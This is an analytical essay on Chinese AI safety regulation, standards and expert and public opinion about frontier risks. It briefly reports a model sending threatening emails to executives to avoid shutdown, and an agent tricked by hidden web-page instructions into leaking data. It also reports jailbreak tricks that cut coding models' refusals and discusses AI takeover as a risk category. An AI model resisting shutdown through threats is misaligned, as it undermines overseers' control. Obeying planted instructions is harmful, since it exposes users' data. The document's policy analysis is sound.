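China's requirements for models come mostly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a regulation from July 2023, and from the technical documents on how to comply with it. Regulators designed it mainly to keep forbidden text and images away from the Chinese public. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 also began to warn about weapons, deception and AI systems that copy themselves, but at first it did not ask anyone to test for these risks.

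### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023. It required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate" and to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). No developer could have guaranteed that the content would be true, because a language model produces likely text and sometimes makes things up, however carefully its developer chose the training data. If a service produced something unacceptable, the provider had three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence. This was nearly as hard, because retraining makes an answer less likely but rarely rules it out.

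The CAC took comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that companies and legal experts also made their views public. Seven government bodies then issued a milder final text on 10 July, which took effect on 15 August. Readers can compare the two versions using the full translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

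| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase it |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to improve it |
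| Unacceptable output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence or mobilise the public |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fines; other laws still apply |

Baidu had lobbied for softer rules, and any AI company would have wanted most of these changes. But the Politburo had called for an "innovation-friendly environment" in late April, so the CAC was also under pressure from above. The economic planning agency co-signed the final text, which promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation.

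The final rules gave companies no such relief on political content. They still ban material that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and still treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. Zou and Zhang conclude that the Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

Two of the changes affected frontier safety, whether or not anyone intended them to. The draft would have required providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software, while the final text mentions only "illegal activities". More importantly, the final text exempts any company or institute that develops and uses generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without any duties under the Measures. If its developers lost control of the model before launch, China's main regulation on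 generative AI would not cover the incident.

### How a service gets registered

Officials call the registration process a "filing", which sounds like sending in a form. Concordia AI compares it to a licensing regime, because regulators test the model and can refuse to register it. Together with a filing guide from the Guangzhou city government, its account gives these steps:

1. The developer assesses its own model, using a bank of test questions on the risks that TC260 has listed.
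2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province and gives regulators access to the model before launch, so that they can check its performance themselves.
3. If the provincial office approves, it passes the application to the national CAC, which must also approve.
4. The CAC gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model goes through a separate registration with its local regulator.

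The CAC had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by the end of 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The increase of 238 in 2024 matches the figure in MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), which also reports 105 apps registered locally. The CAC registered another 446 services in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

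These numbers mostly reflect how fast the market grew. They count only the services that passed the process, so they don't measure how strict it is. Still, by the end of 2025 officials had examined hundreds of models before release, which gave them a good deal of practice.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI thinks regulators could use the same process for other dangers. If the CAC began to worry that AI could help people develop biological weapons, it could require developers to include that risk in their self-assessments (Ng, *AI Policy in China*, 2024). This seems right, and it would be much quicker than creating a new agency. Adding risks to the self-assessments would not help with models that stay inside a laboratory, since those never enter the process.

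### What the February 2024 test could detect

The self-assessments largely follow a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It sorts risks into five categories and focuses mainly on violations of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial misconduct.

TC260 could be precise when it had a clear goal. One of its tests requires a developer to draw a random sample of at least 4,000 items from its training data, and at least 96 percent of them must be acceptable.

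A random sample of 4,000 is a reasonable test for common problems. It will usually estimate the share of unacceptable material to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, however large the collection is. If 10 percent of a developer's data were pornography or banned political writing, the sample would almost certainly reveal it.

The test would be nearly useless against rare but dangerous material. If one text in a million explained how to make a virus more contagious, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4 percent chance of including one. Even then, the developer could still pass with 159 other failures. A model may need only a few good sources to learn something dangerous, so the proportion of bad material is the wrong measure of this risk. A developer would have to search all its data for the dangerous subjects.

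TC260 did mention dangers of this kind, advising providers to pay close attention to "long-term risks", including a model's ability to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and its possible use in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons. But Ng points out that there were no concrete testing requirements for any of them. With no sample to draw or pass mark to meet, a company could more or less comply just by being aware of the risks.

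TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, which would carry more authority. The first draft, in May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks. TC260 may have lost interest in them, or decided that a standard should contain only requirements an assessor can check.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Four months later, TC260 covered these risks at greater length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which matched types of risk with possible responses. It released the framework on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week.

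TC260's framework separates inherent risks, which come from the technology's models, data and systems, from application risks, which come from its use. It sorts application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The real-world risks include AI helping people without expert training to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The ethical risks include the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

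TC260's framework lists an AI takeover as an ethical risk, alongside AI's effects on "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", a phrase that Sheehan and Singer quote from it. This classification is odd because if a model evades human control, the likely cause is a flaw in how its developers designed or trained it, which would belong with the inherent risks. The choice suggests that the drafters took loss of control seriously enough to include it but thought of it as a distant problem for society, with no immediate consequences for engineers.

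TC260 recommended research into explaining how AI systems reach their results, a way to track and share information about safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards. None of this was binding, so a company that ignored it could still register its chatbot. Geopolitechs describes the framework as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. TC260 released it jointly with CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, under the guidance of the CAC. Alibaba, Huawei and many of the country's leading research institutes contributed. Sheehan and Singer found nearly thirty risks in it and three main changes:

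- TC260 warned that defects in an open-source model could spread to everything that people build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". The authors consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open models. The proposed remedy was only to assess the spread of such defects more thoroughly.
- It predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, where version 1.0 had referred only vaguely to changing views on employment.
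- It gave more detail on weapons and loss of control. Developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data, and AI systems should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

The advice on weapons data addresses the weakness of the 4,000-item sample, since it concerns specific subjects and not an overall percentage. But it doesn't fully cover the danger TC260 described. The committee worried that terrorists could learn about weapons through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. A model that learned nothing about nerve gas in training could still find a paper on it this way.

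In one of the expert commentaries that accompanied version 2.0, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology counted its attention to extreme risks among the most important updates, because it brought existential risks into "policy considerations". "Considerations" is a fair word, since version 2.0 was no more binding than version 1.0.

TC260 also proposed to grade AI risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Under the CAC's rules, a service's duties depended on whether it could influence the public. If regulators adopted the new grading system, a model's abilities would count too. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

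The committee had issued version 3.0 of the framework by 23 September 2026, according to Concordia AI. Earlier that month, Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

### From warnings to standards

A framework starts to affect companies once it becomes standards that they must meet, or that customers and regulators expect them to meet. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put it into effect. According to Concordia AI, some of these would deal with loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

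Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with its own similar voluntary framework. As evidence, they point to standards from the plan that were in force by October 2025, but the ones they mention are about labelling AI-generated content. TC260 evidently found it easier to finish standards for a problem the CAC already regulated.

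On 20 March 2026 TC260 created a working group, WG9, to draft national standards for AI safety. An emerging-technology group that also dealt with quantum computing had previously done most of this work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who wants safety to improve as fast as capability. Zhou had already spent two years arguing for more safety research. His four deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which mostly deal with cybersecurity and policing.

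WG9 first met on 31 March, at a TC260 "Standards Week" in Zhuhai that SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes. Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. But the six priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were closer to existing products:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
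- chatbots that imitate people
- AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Neither biological weapons nor loss of control is on the list, although work on agents and guardrails could cover part of both.

Agents were a priority partly because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT explained that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the title got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the software. The committee had taken a year and a half to move from its first framework to a working group on AI safety, but practical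 guidance on OpenClaw, a popular product with obvious security holes, came within weeks.

Work on standards for agents may still lead regulators to address loss of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a report that proposes eight new standards for agents. Most of the report concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Engineers could build and test these measures, unlike a general instruction to keep AI under human control.

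WG9 held its second full meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

### CAICT's tests and the question of "consciousness"

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has published a series of long reports on AI safety since November 2023. According to Concordia AI, CAICT researchers discussed both loss of control and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in four reports from September and December 2024. CAICT also runs tests, so readers can compare the dangers it wrote about with the ones it measured.

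In April 2024 CAICT and the industry alliance AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of test questions on ethics, data security and content security. Most of it dealt with familiar content problems, but it also included questions about hazardous chemicals and a group of items on AI "consciousness". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* names two topics in the original benchmark, "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity".

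CAICT's testers placed hostility to humans under the heading of consciousness, which is odd because whether a system has experiences is a separate question from whether it will harm anyone. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues had named machine consciousness as a main source of danger in 2021, so the testers were following an established line of Chinese thought. Their test items did at least cover something that the CAC's registration process ignored.

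CAICT then published less about these subjects. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts. Its researchers later cited a test in which all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. The only other results CAICT published that year were from its test of 15 coding models, two of which it rated as high risk. According to Concordia AI, people without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When the testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

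These results are useful because they measure whether an amateur could get something that works, which is a much better indicator of danger than whether a chatbot gives an offensive answer. They also concern a frontier risk for which CAICT could build a test fairly easily, because a tester can run code and see what it does.

CAICT published the coding results in November 2025 with a 58-page report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence "medium-low priority", judging the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

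The third factor is hard to defend for a danger of this kind, because if a good safeguard takes years to develop, the immaturity of the technology is a reason to start early. The ranking also has to change as the evidence changes. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the indices on its frontier risk monitor had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

CAICT's researchers wrote that foreign evaluators tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators looked more at whether models complied with domestic laws, policies and values. Their report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed its importance.

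On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, with a new section on frontier safety that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. The first results covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Years of content regulation may have made developers better at preventing harmful text than harmful actions. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in version 2.0, and as of that spring Concordia AI did not know when CAICT would run the frontier tests.

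### The drafts of an AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced plans for a national AI law, which could give regulators powers that neither the Interim Measures nor a voluntary standard provides. Two groups of legal scholars wrote their own drafts. The first draft from the group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) was public by August 2023, when specialists discussed it in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The other group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft in 2024.

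According to Ng, both drafts set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exempt open-source AI. Size is convenient because a developer knows it before training begins, but it is a crude measure of risk, since a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes poetry. The open-source exemption is harder to justify on safety grounds because it would cover many of China's strongest models.

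Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have since looked for a middle way. They argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in their abilities could quickly change this. They propose a permanent centre to assess the risks, and three levels of control that depend on what a model can do and how widely it could spread.

Both drafting groups have become more explicit about extreme risks. In early 2026 the CASS group outlined a fourth version of its model law. It would require developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products depend, to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would extend to agents. In a published list of research topics, Zhang's university called for frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability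 for extreme risks.

In an essay that Concordia AI summarises, Zhou Hui argues that after passing a general AI law, China should let the State Council suspend the development or use of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence. His proposal would close the gap that the Interim Measures left by letting the government act before a model reached the public. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars do not agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

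The government has also come to treat the law as less urgent. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from its 2025 plan, as Zhang noted in a commentary translated by Geopolitechs. In July 2024, an official of the legislature had already signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and testing policies locally. By that autumn, Ng's colleagues had identified six provincial-level governments with policies on general AI or large models. Most of these policies were intended to promote the technology.

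The law returned to the agenda in 2026. In March the head of the legislature's Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council included faster work on comprehensive legislation in its annual plan, MLex reported in *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, spoke of speeding up the AI law itself, according to the technology news site TMTPost.

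China still had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, the business news outlet Caixin reported. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, another official of the planning agency, had again promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. She also said the government would set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If the drafters take that literally, Chinese rules would for the first time apply to powerful models during training.

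## How widely the concern was shared, and who disagreed

It is hard to say how many Chinese experts agreed with the senior scientists who had warned by 2024 that AI might escape human control. Most of the evidence comes from people who went looking for worried experts. Other scientists and officials thought that falling behind the United States was the greater danger, or that large language models were overrated.

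### What the sources can prove

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by experts and officials in both countries. For China, they began with the Chinese term for general AI and added search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and gave priority to officials and to academics who advise them. They write that they did not try to describe the debate over how likely the risks are. Experts who dismissed the subject would rarely have used these search terms, and Wasil and Durgin would have had no reason to include those who did.

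Some of the statements they found are also conditional, so a reader can agree with them without believing the condition will ever be met. For example, Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems would bring disaster if they defended a "right to survive" by harming people.

Concordia AI's review of expert opinion in *The State of AI Safety in China* is similarly limited. It covers joint statements with foreigners, calls for safety spending, biosecurity, and warnings to party audiences, so it had no obvious place for experts without such worries. On biosecurity, its evidence that "multiple experts" had begun to write about AI comes from three sources: the director of a Tianjin University centre, a researcher at a State Council think tank, and a CAICT report that cited a UN document. Concordia AI fairly calls this discussion "nascent".

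These sources show that influential people held the view, but not how common it was, because nobody recorded how many experts disagreed or had no opinion. Among the compilers, Wasil and Durgin refer to an "influential minority", and Concordia AI refers to "a small but influential group".

Concordia AI also helped to create some of the activity it reports. It hosted forums, co-wrote a risk framework, organised China's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and served as a deputy chief expert on AIIA's safety committee. It has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but it says that none of this work was related to the report and that no government funds it. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote a *Time* article titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", which is listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. In July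 2026, Concordia AI hosted another forum at WAIC, launched a new version of its risk monitor there, and reported on both in its newsletter.

Concordia AI's conflict of interest is no reason to dismiss its work, because it discloses the conflict, publishes its lists of papers and documents so that others can check them, and has often reported disappointing results. The problem is that no organisation with the opposite interest does comparable work, such as publishing a regular newsletter on Chinese experts who think that AI safety is a distraction.

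Later evidence of the subject's reach has the same limits. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, from July 2026, draws on more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were often urgent and credible, though they tended to avoid discussing competition with the United States and the party's control of AI. The debate had clearly spread well beyond conferences, but a sample made up only of articles about AI safety essays can't show what readers of other articles think.

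### Surveys of experts

A better test of how widely the concern was shared is to choose experts for their knowledge of AI and then ask what worries them. For *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, Xu and Castro (2024) interviewed 24 people between March and June 2024, 19 of them from China. They asked, "What worries you most about AI safety?" and classified only each person's first answer.

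Seventeen of the 24 named what Xu and Castro call safety risks, such as unreliable systems or self-driving car accidents. Four named harms to society, such as deepfake fraud, and three named existential risks. Xu and Castro associate concern about existential risks with the Chinese experts. If all three were Chinese, they made up about 16 percent of the Chinese sample.

That figure probably understates the concern, since an expert's second answer didn't count. The "safety" category also included AI systems that fail to reflect human goals and values, which is the alignment problem. The sample is small and not random, but it is a better guide to how experts ranked the dangers than a list of people who signed a statement about extinction.

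Zeng Yi, one of the worried scientists, ran the other useful survey with his colleagues a few days after the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) reports that 566 people across China answered the anonymous online questionnaire. About 33 percent supported some form of pause, 31 percent opposed one and 30 percent thought it would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, 46 percent opposed a pause.

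Some opponents thought that large models would do more good than harm, or that nobody could really stop development. Others called the letter "just a show". The most sceptical said that large models were overrated, that neither current nor future AI could exceed human imagination, and that the fears were therefore "meaningless". Some did not want state investment to favour large models at all.

However, 91 percent of all respondents wanted a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in social services, as did 81 percent of those who worked on large models. Few people object to ethics, and the question did not specify what the framework would require, so someone worried about privacy and someone worried about extinction could both say yes. Respondents split three ways on the pause question, which involved a specific sacrifice.

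Career incentives may hide some concern. Fu Jie, the interpretability researcher who told Sixth Tone that awareness had risen noticeably, also said his safety work "doesn't necessarily guarantee a reward career-wise". A younger researcher who shares his worries might therefore choose another subject.

### The fear of falling behind

In August 2024, The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* divided China's elite into two camps. It counted Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng among the "doomers", who believe that unchecked AI could threaten humanity and who tend to want stricter rules. It counted Yin Hejun, the science minister, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop general AI, among the "accelerationists", who stress the benefits. The science ministry, economic planners and most security officials leaned towards faster development, while the industry ministry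 told researchers to test models for threats to humans.

The slogan in Yin's essay, "development is the greatest security", has a serious argument behind it. Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers then defeated and humiliated the country. According to the magazine Asterisk, the usual lesson is that "those who fall behind get beaten", a line Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin.

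American chip restrictions made the lesson seem current. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, two Chinese academics whose article Arcesati and Creemers discuss in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, thought that the United States was using its lead in AI to preserve its dominance. They expected generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots", and feared that Western countries would use it to manipulate Chinese public opinion.

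If they were right, slowing down alone would leave China dependent on a rival that could cut off its supplies. It would also make China only a little safer from runaway AI, because a system that escaped from a laboratory in California could do as much damage in Beijing as one built there.

The worried scientists answer, fairly convincingly, that keeping up with the United States does not protect China from a system neither country can control, and that a race gives both countries a reason to skip precautions. Yao said in July 2024 that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. The weakness in their answer is that the international rules they want depend on American cooperation, which Chinese scientists cannot deliver.

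The scientists also found some support in the study guide to the Third Plenum, which Xi reportedly edited himself. According to The Economist, the guide requires that AI always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". Yin also supported AI ethics and international cooperation. He differed from Yao mainly over the burden of proof. Yin wanted to avoid rules that suppressed innovation, while Yao and his co-signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe.

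The Economist cited new state grants for research on aligning AI with human values as a sign of the doomers' influence. The amounts suggest that this influence was limited. One of the first calls for such projects, from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, offered a total of 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only two of its six research directions concerned safety.

In August 2024, The Economist also blamed the disagreement for the national AI law's disappearance from the government's agenda. That was too strong, since the State Council's May plan still listed the law as under preparation, but the dispute may well have slowed the drafting.

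### Doubts about large language models

Other critics thought the technology did not justify the excitement about AI. Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) quotes Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, as saying that people exaggerated isolated successes and generalised from them, "leading to overpromises". Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the CAC, said that large models were still some way from being real tools of production.

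Robin Li of Baidu complained in November 2023 that companies were wasting resources by building one foundation model after another. Six months earlier he had warned about losing control of advanced AI. Baidu had its own foundation model to sell, so he had an interest in discouraging competitors.

If these critics are right, the immediate dangers are wasted money and disappointed hopes. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces rushing into AI would end up with overcapacity and bad debts, and Xi asked in July 2025 whether every province needed to develop the same few industries. Cai Fang, a labour economist, argued that technological progress does not trickle down to employment. Their concerns about AI do not make them part of the movement for frontier safety.

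Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that many leading Chinese scientists doubted such models could reach general AI by themselves. The scientists thought that the models learned patterns in text without experience of the physical world, used too much data and computing power, and reasoned poorly. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, added that the models could not detect their own errors or identify the causes. Zhu compared China's progress on large language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

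Several of these critics were also among the scientists worried about AI. Zhang Ya-Qin said that language models do not "truly understand the physical world". Huang Tiejun wanted to combine them with robots and simulations of the brain, and Zeng was building a brain-inspired system. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who signed the Venice statement on AI safety, thought that larger models still had a long way to go but that size alone would not guarantee general AI. These scientists saw language models as only one route to dangerous AI, so they remained concerned despite their doubts about that route.

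Doubt about language models is a better argument against expecting disaster soon. If the current method leads nowhere, there may be decades to prepare. But a system doesn't need humanlike understanding to help an amateur write attack code, as CAICT's tests later showed. In June 2025, Yao described another example, a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. Large models have also improved greatly since most of these criticisms were made, including at the mathematical reasoning Zhu said they lacked.

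The reports on sceptics also have a selection problem. Hannas and colleagues set out to document criticism and chose 24 papers as examples of Chinese research on the models' shortcomings. They concluded that "an influential part" of China's AI community shared Western critics' doubts. Wasil and Durgin could make only a similarly limited claim about the scientists who were worried.

Fu goes further and calls scepticism the "prevailing consensus". He cites only one survey for this, and acknowledges that it dates from March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot. In the survey that Zeng's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence conducted about three weeks later, 86 percent of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

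State-linked bodies didn't agree on the timing either. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority, while a report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of risks to "even human survival". Concordia AI's newsletter covered both reports in the same issue.

### General AI as a national project

Zhu agrees with the sceptics about language models but wants China to build general AI by other means. He has compared its importance to that of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China long-range nuclear weapons. The Economist counts him as an accelerationist mainly because of that comparison.

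Yet Zhu also warned delegates of China's top political advisory body that people might lose control of general AI. In the same speech, he discussed ways to achieve it and China's competitive advantages. To keep control, he proposed giving the machine a "heart", meaning a value system and cognitive structure that would align it with human norms.

Zhu sees the danger partly as a reason to build the right kind of AI. A large language model is hard to interpret and picks up its values indirectly from text and training. If engineers could design a system around explicit values from the start, it might be safer as well as more capable. A country that left this work to others would also have no say over the system's values. This position suits the government, which funds research on giving AI values that reflect the needs of both the people and the state.

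Nobody has shown how to choose an AI's motives reliably. In their 2021 paper, Gao Wen, Huang and their colleagues found problems with every method of doing so, and the Venice signatories said in 2024 that the necessary science did not exist. If Zhu's programme produced general AI before solving that problem, good intentions would not make the machine controllable.

Several parts of the state backed general AI. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for work on "new paths" to it, including robots and brain-inspired systems. Wu Zhaohui, who had represented China at the Bletchley summit, said in March 2024 that the country should pursue several routes to it. Johnson (2025) argues that the party cares about more than practical applications, and notes that by April 2025 Shanghai had divided general AI into distinct subfields.

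Zhu, Gao and Zheng Nanning are hard to sort into two camps because all three helped to promote Chinese AI and also warned about it. Gao wrote in party newspapers in late 2023 that general AI could lead to the "extinction of humanity", although he later described such AI as distant. In July 2025 Zheng, who had lectured the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned of losing control of systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A more useful division might be between people who thought the danger should affect the pace of development and people who thought engineers could deal with it as development continued.

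### What the public thought

Chinese polls on extreme AI risks are of poor quality. In an early March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63 percent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to "loss of control". According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. The phrase could have covered anything from a flood of deepfakes to a machine takeover. The pollsters did not ask people to weigh the danger against the benefits.

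A more careful survey followed in April. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University. They recruited them through online platforms open only to students there and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan.

| Proposition | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
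| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

The last result may be weaker evidence against widespread fear than it looks, because the wording is awkward. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about a threat to humanity, then reported the answers as agreement or disagreement. A student who believed in the threat but did not worry about it could have chosen either.

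Students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had ranked AI lowest in a similar poll, so this result is not unique to China. The students seemed to take existential risk more seriously when they compared it with AI's other risks. When Corvino and Li asked which of those risks was most concerning, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

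These students may help to run the country one day, but they aren't a representative sample of its population. They also had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, which could have discouraged some from criticising official policy. Corvino and Li point out that the large majorities for regulation and for cooperation with the United States match the government's preferences.

More recent international surveys show that the Chinese public is very optimistic about AI. In Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, cited by Asterisk, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. A 2025 KPMG survey in 47 countries, cited in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), found that 69 percent of respondents in China and 35 percent in the United States thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The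 two Chinese figures are at least 16 points apart, which is a good reason not to rely too much on either, but both are far above the American figures. An Ipsos survey had put Chinese optimism at 78 percent in 2022, so the scientists' warnings do not seem to have made the public much less optimistic.

The optimism may partly reflect what people were allowed to say and read. The New York Times reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving technology and that state media compared fears for taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. China also has no independent trade unions, and in the West such unions have been among the loudest critics of AI.

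### Why people can fear AI and still want it

People are often both optimistic and fearful about AI. In Zeng's 2023 survey, 86 percent expected large models to be good for society and 33 percent supported a pause. Those figures add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of respondents held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 40 percent of Corvino and Li's students thought both that AI would do more good than harm and that it would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. In March 2023 the World Economic Forum (2023) also reported a survey that found significantly higher concern about AI in China, India and Indonesia, although other polls have found people in China unusually hopeful.

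One explanation is that people expect somebody to control the danger, so they can admit that AI is dangerous without wanting to stop it. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), which reproduces the summary of Concordia AI's first major report, mentions a survey in which scholars and members of the public saw existential risks from general AI but still wanted it developed. Concordia AI inferred that they considered the risks controllable. The demand for regulation fits this explanation, as do the comments of parents who told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful.

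Others may support AI because they see no alternative. Asterisk traces this attitude to the 1990s, when more than 24 million state workers lost their jobs in market reforms while other people quickly grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the next opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have the agent OpenClaw installed, despite official security warnings. People in those queues might tell a pollster that AI is beneficial because they enjoy it or because they fear what will happen to them without it.

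The same reasoning applies to a country. An official who believes AI is both dangerous and inevitable can want China to develop it quickly and also want a way to stop it in an emergency. Most pollsters give people no way to express this combination of views, because they ask whether AI's benefits exceed its harms, not whether people feel free to refuse it.

Public opinion is a poor guide to what the leadership believes. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, argues that the views of the party and of Chinese citizens need not be strongly correlated and can move in opposite directions. He thought Xi and the government were taking extreme risks more seriously, although most polls found Chinese people were less worried about AI than Westerners.

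## Conviction, diplomacy or a different idea of safety: how to explain the shift

Chinese scientists and officials talked more about frontier AI risks in 2024 than in 2022, but observers disagree about why. Some think senior scientists persuaded part of the leadership that the danger was real. Others think the state wanted a say in international rules and found safety experts useful for getting it. Sceptics think foreigners have mistaken the party's long-standing concern with political security for their own idea of safety.

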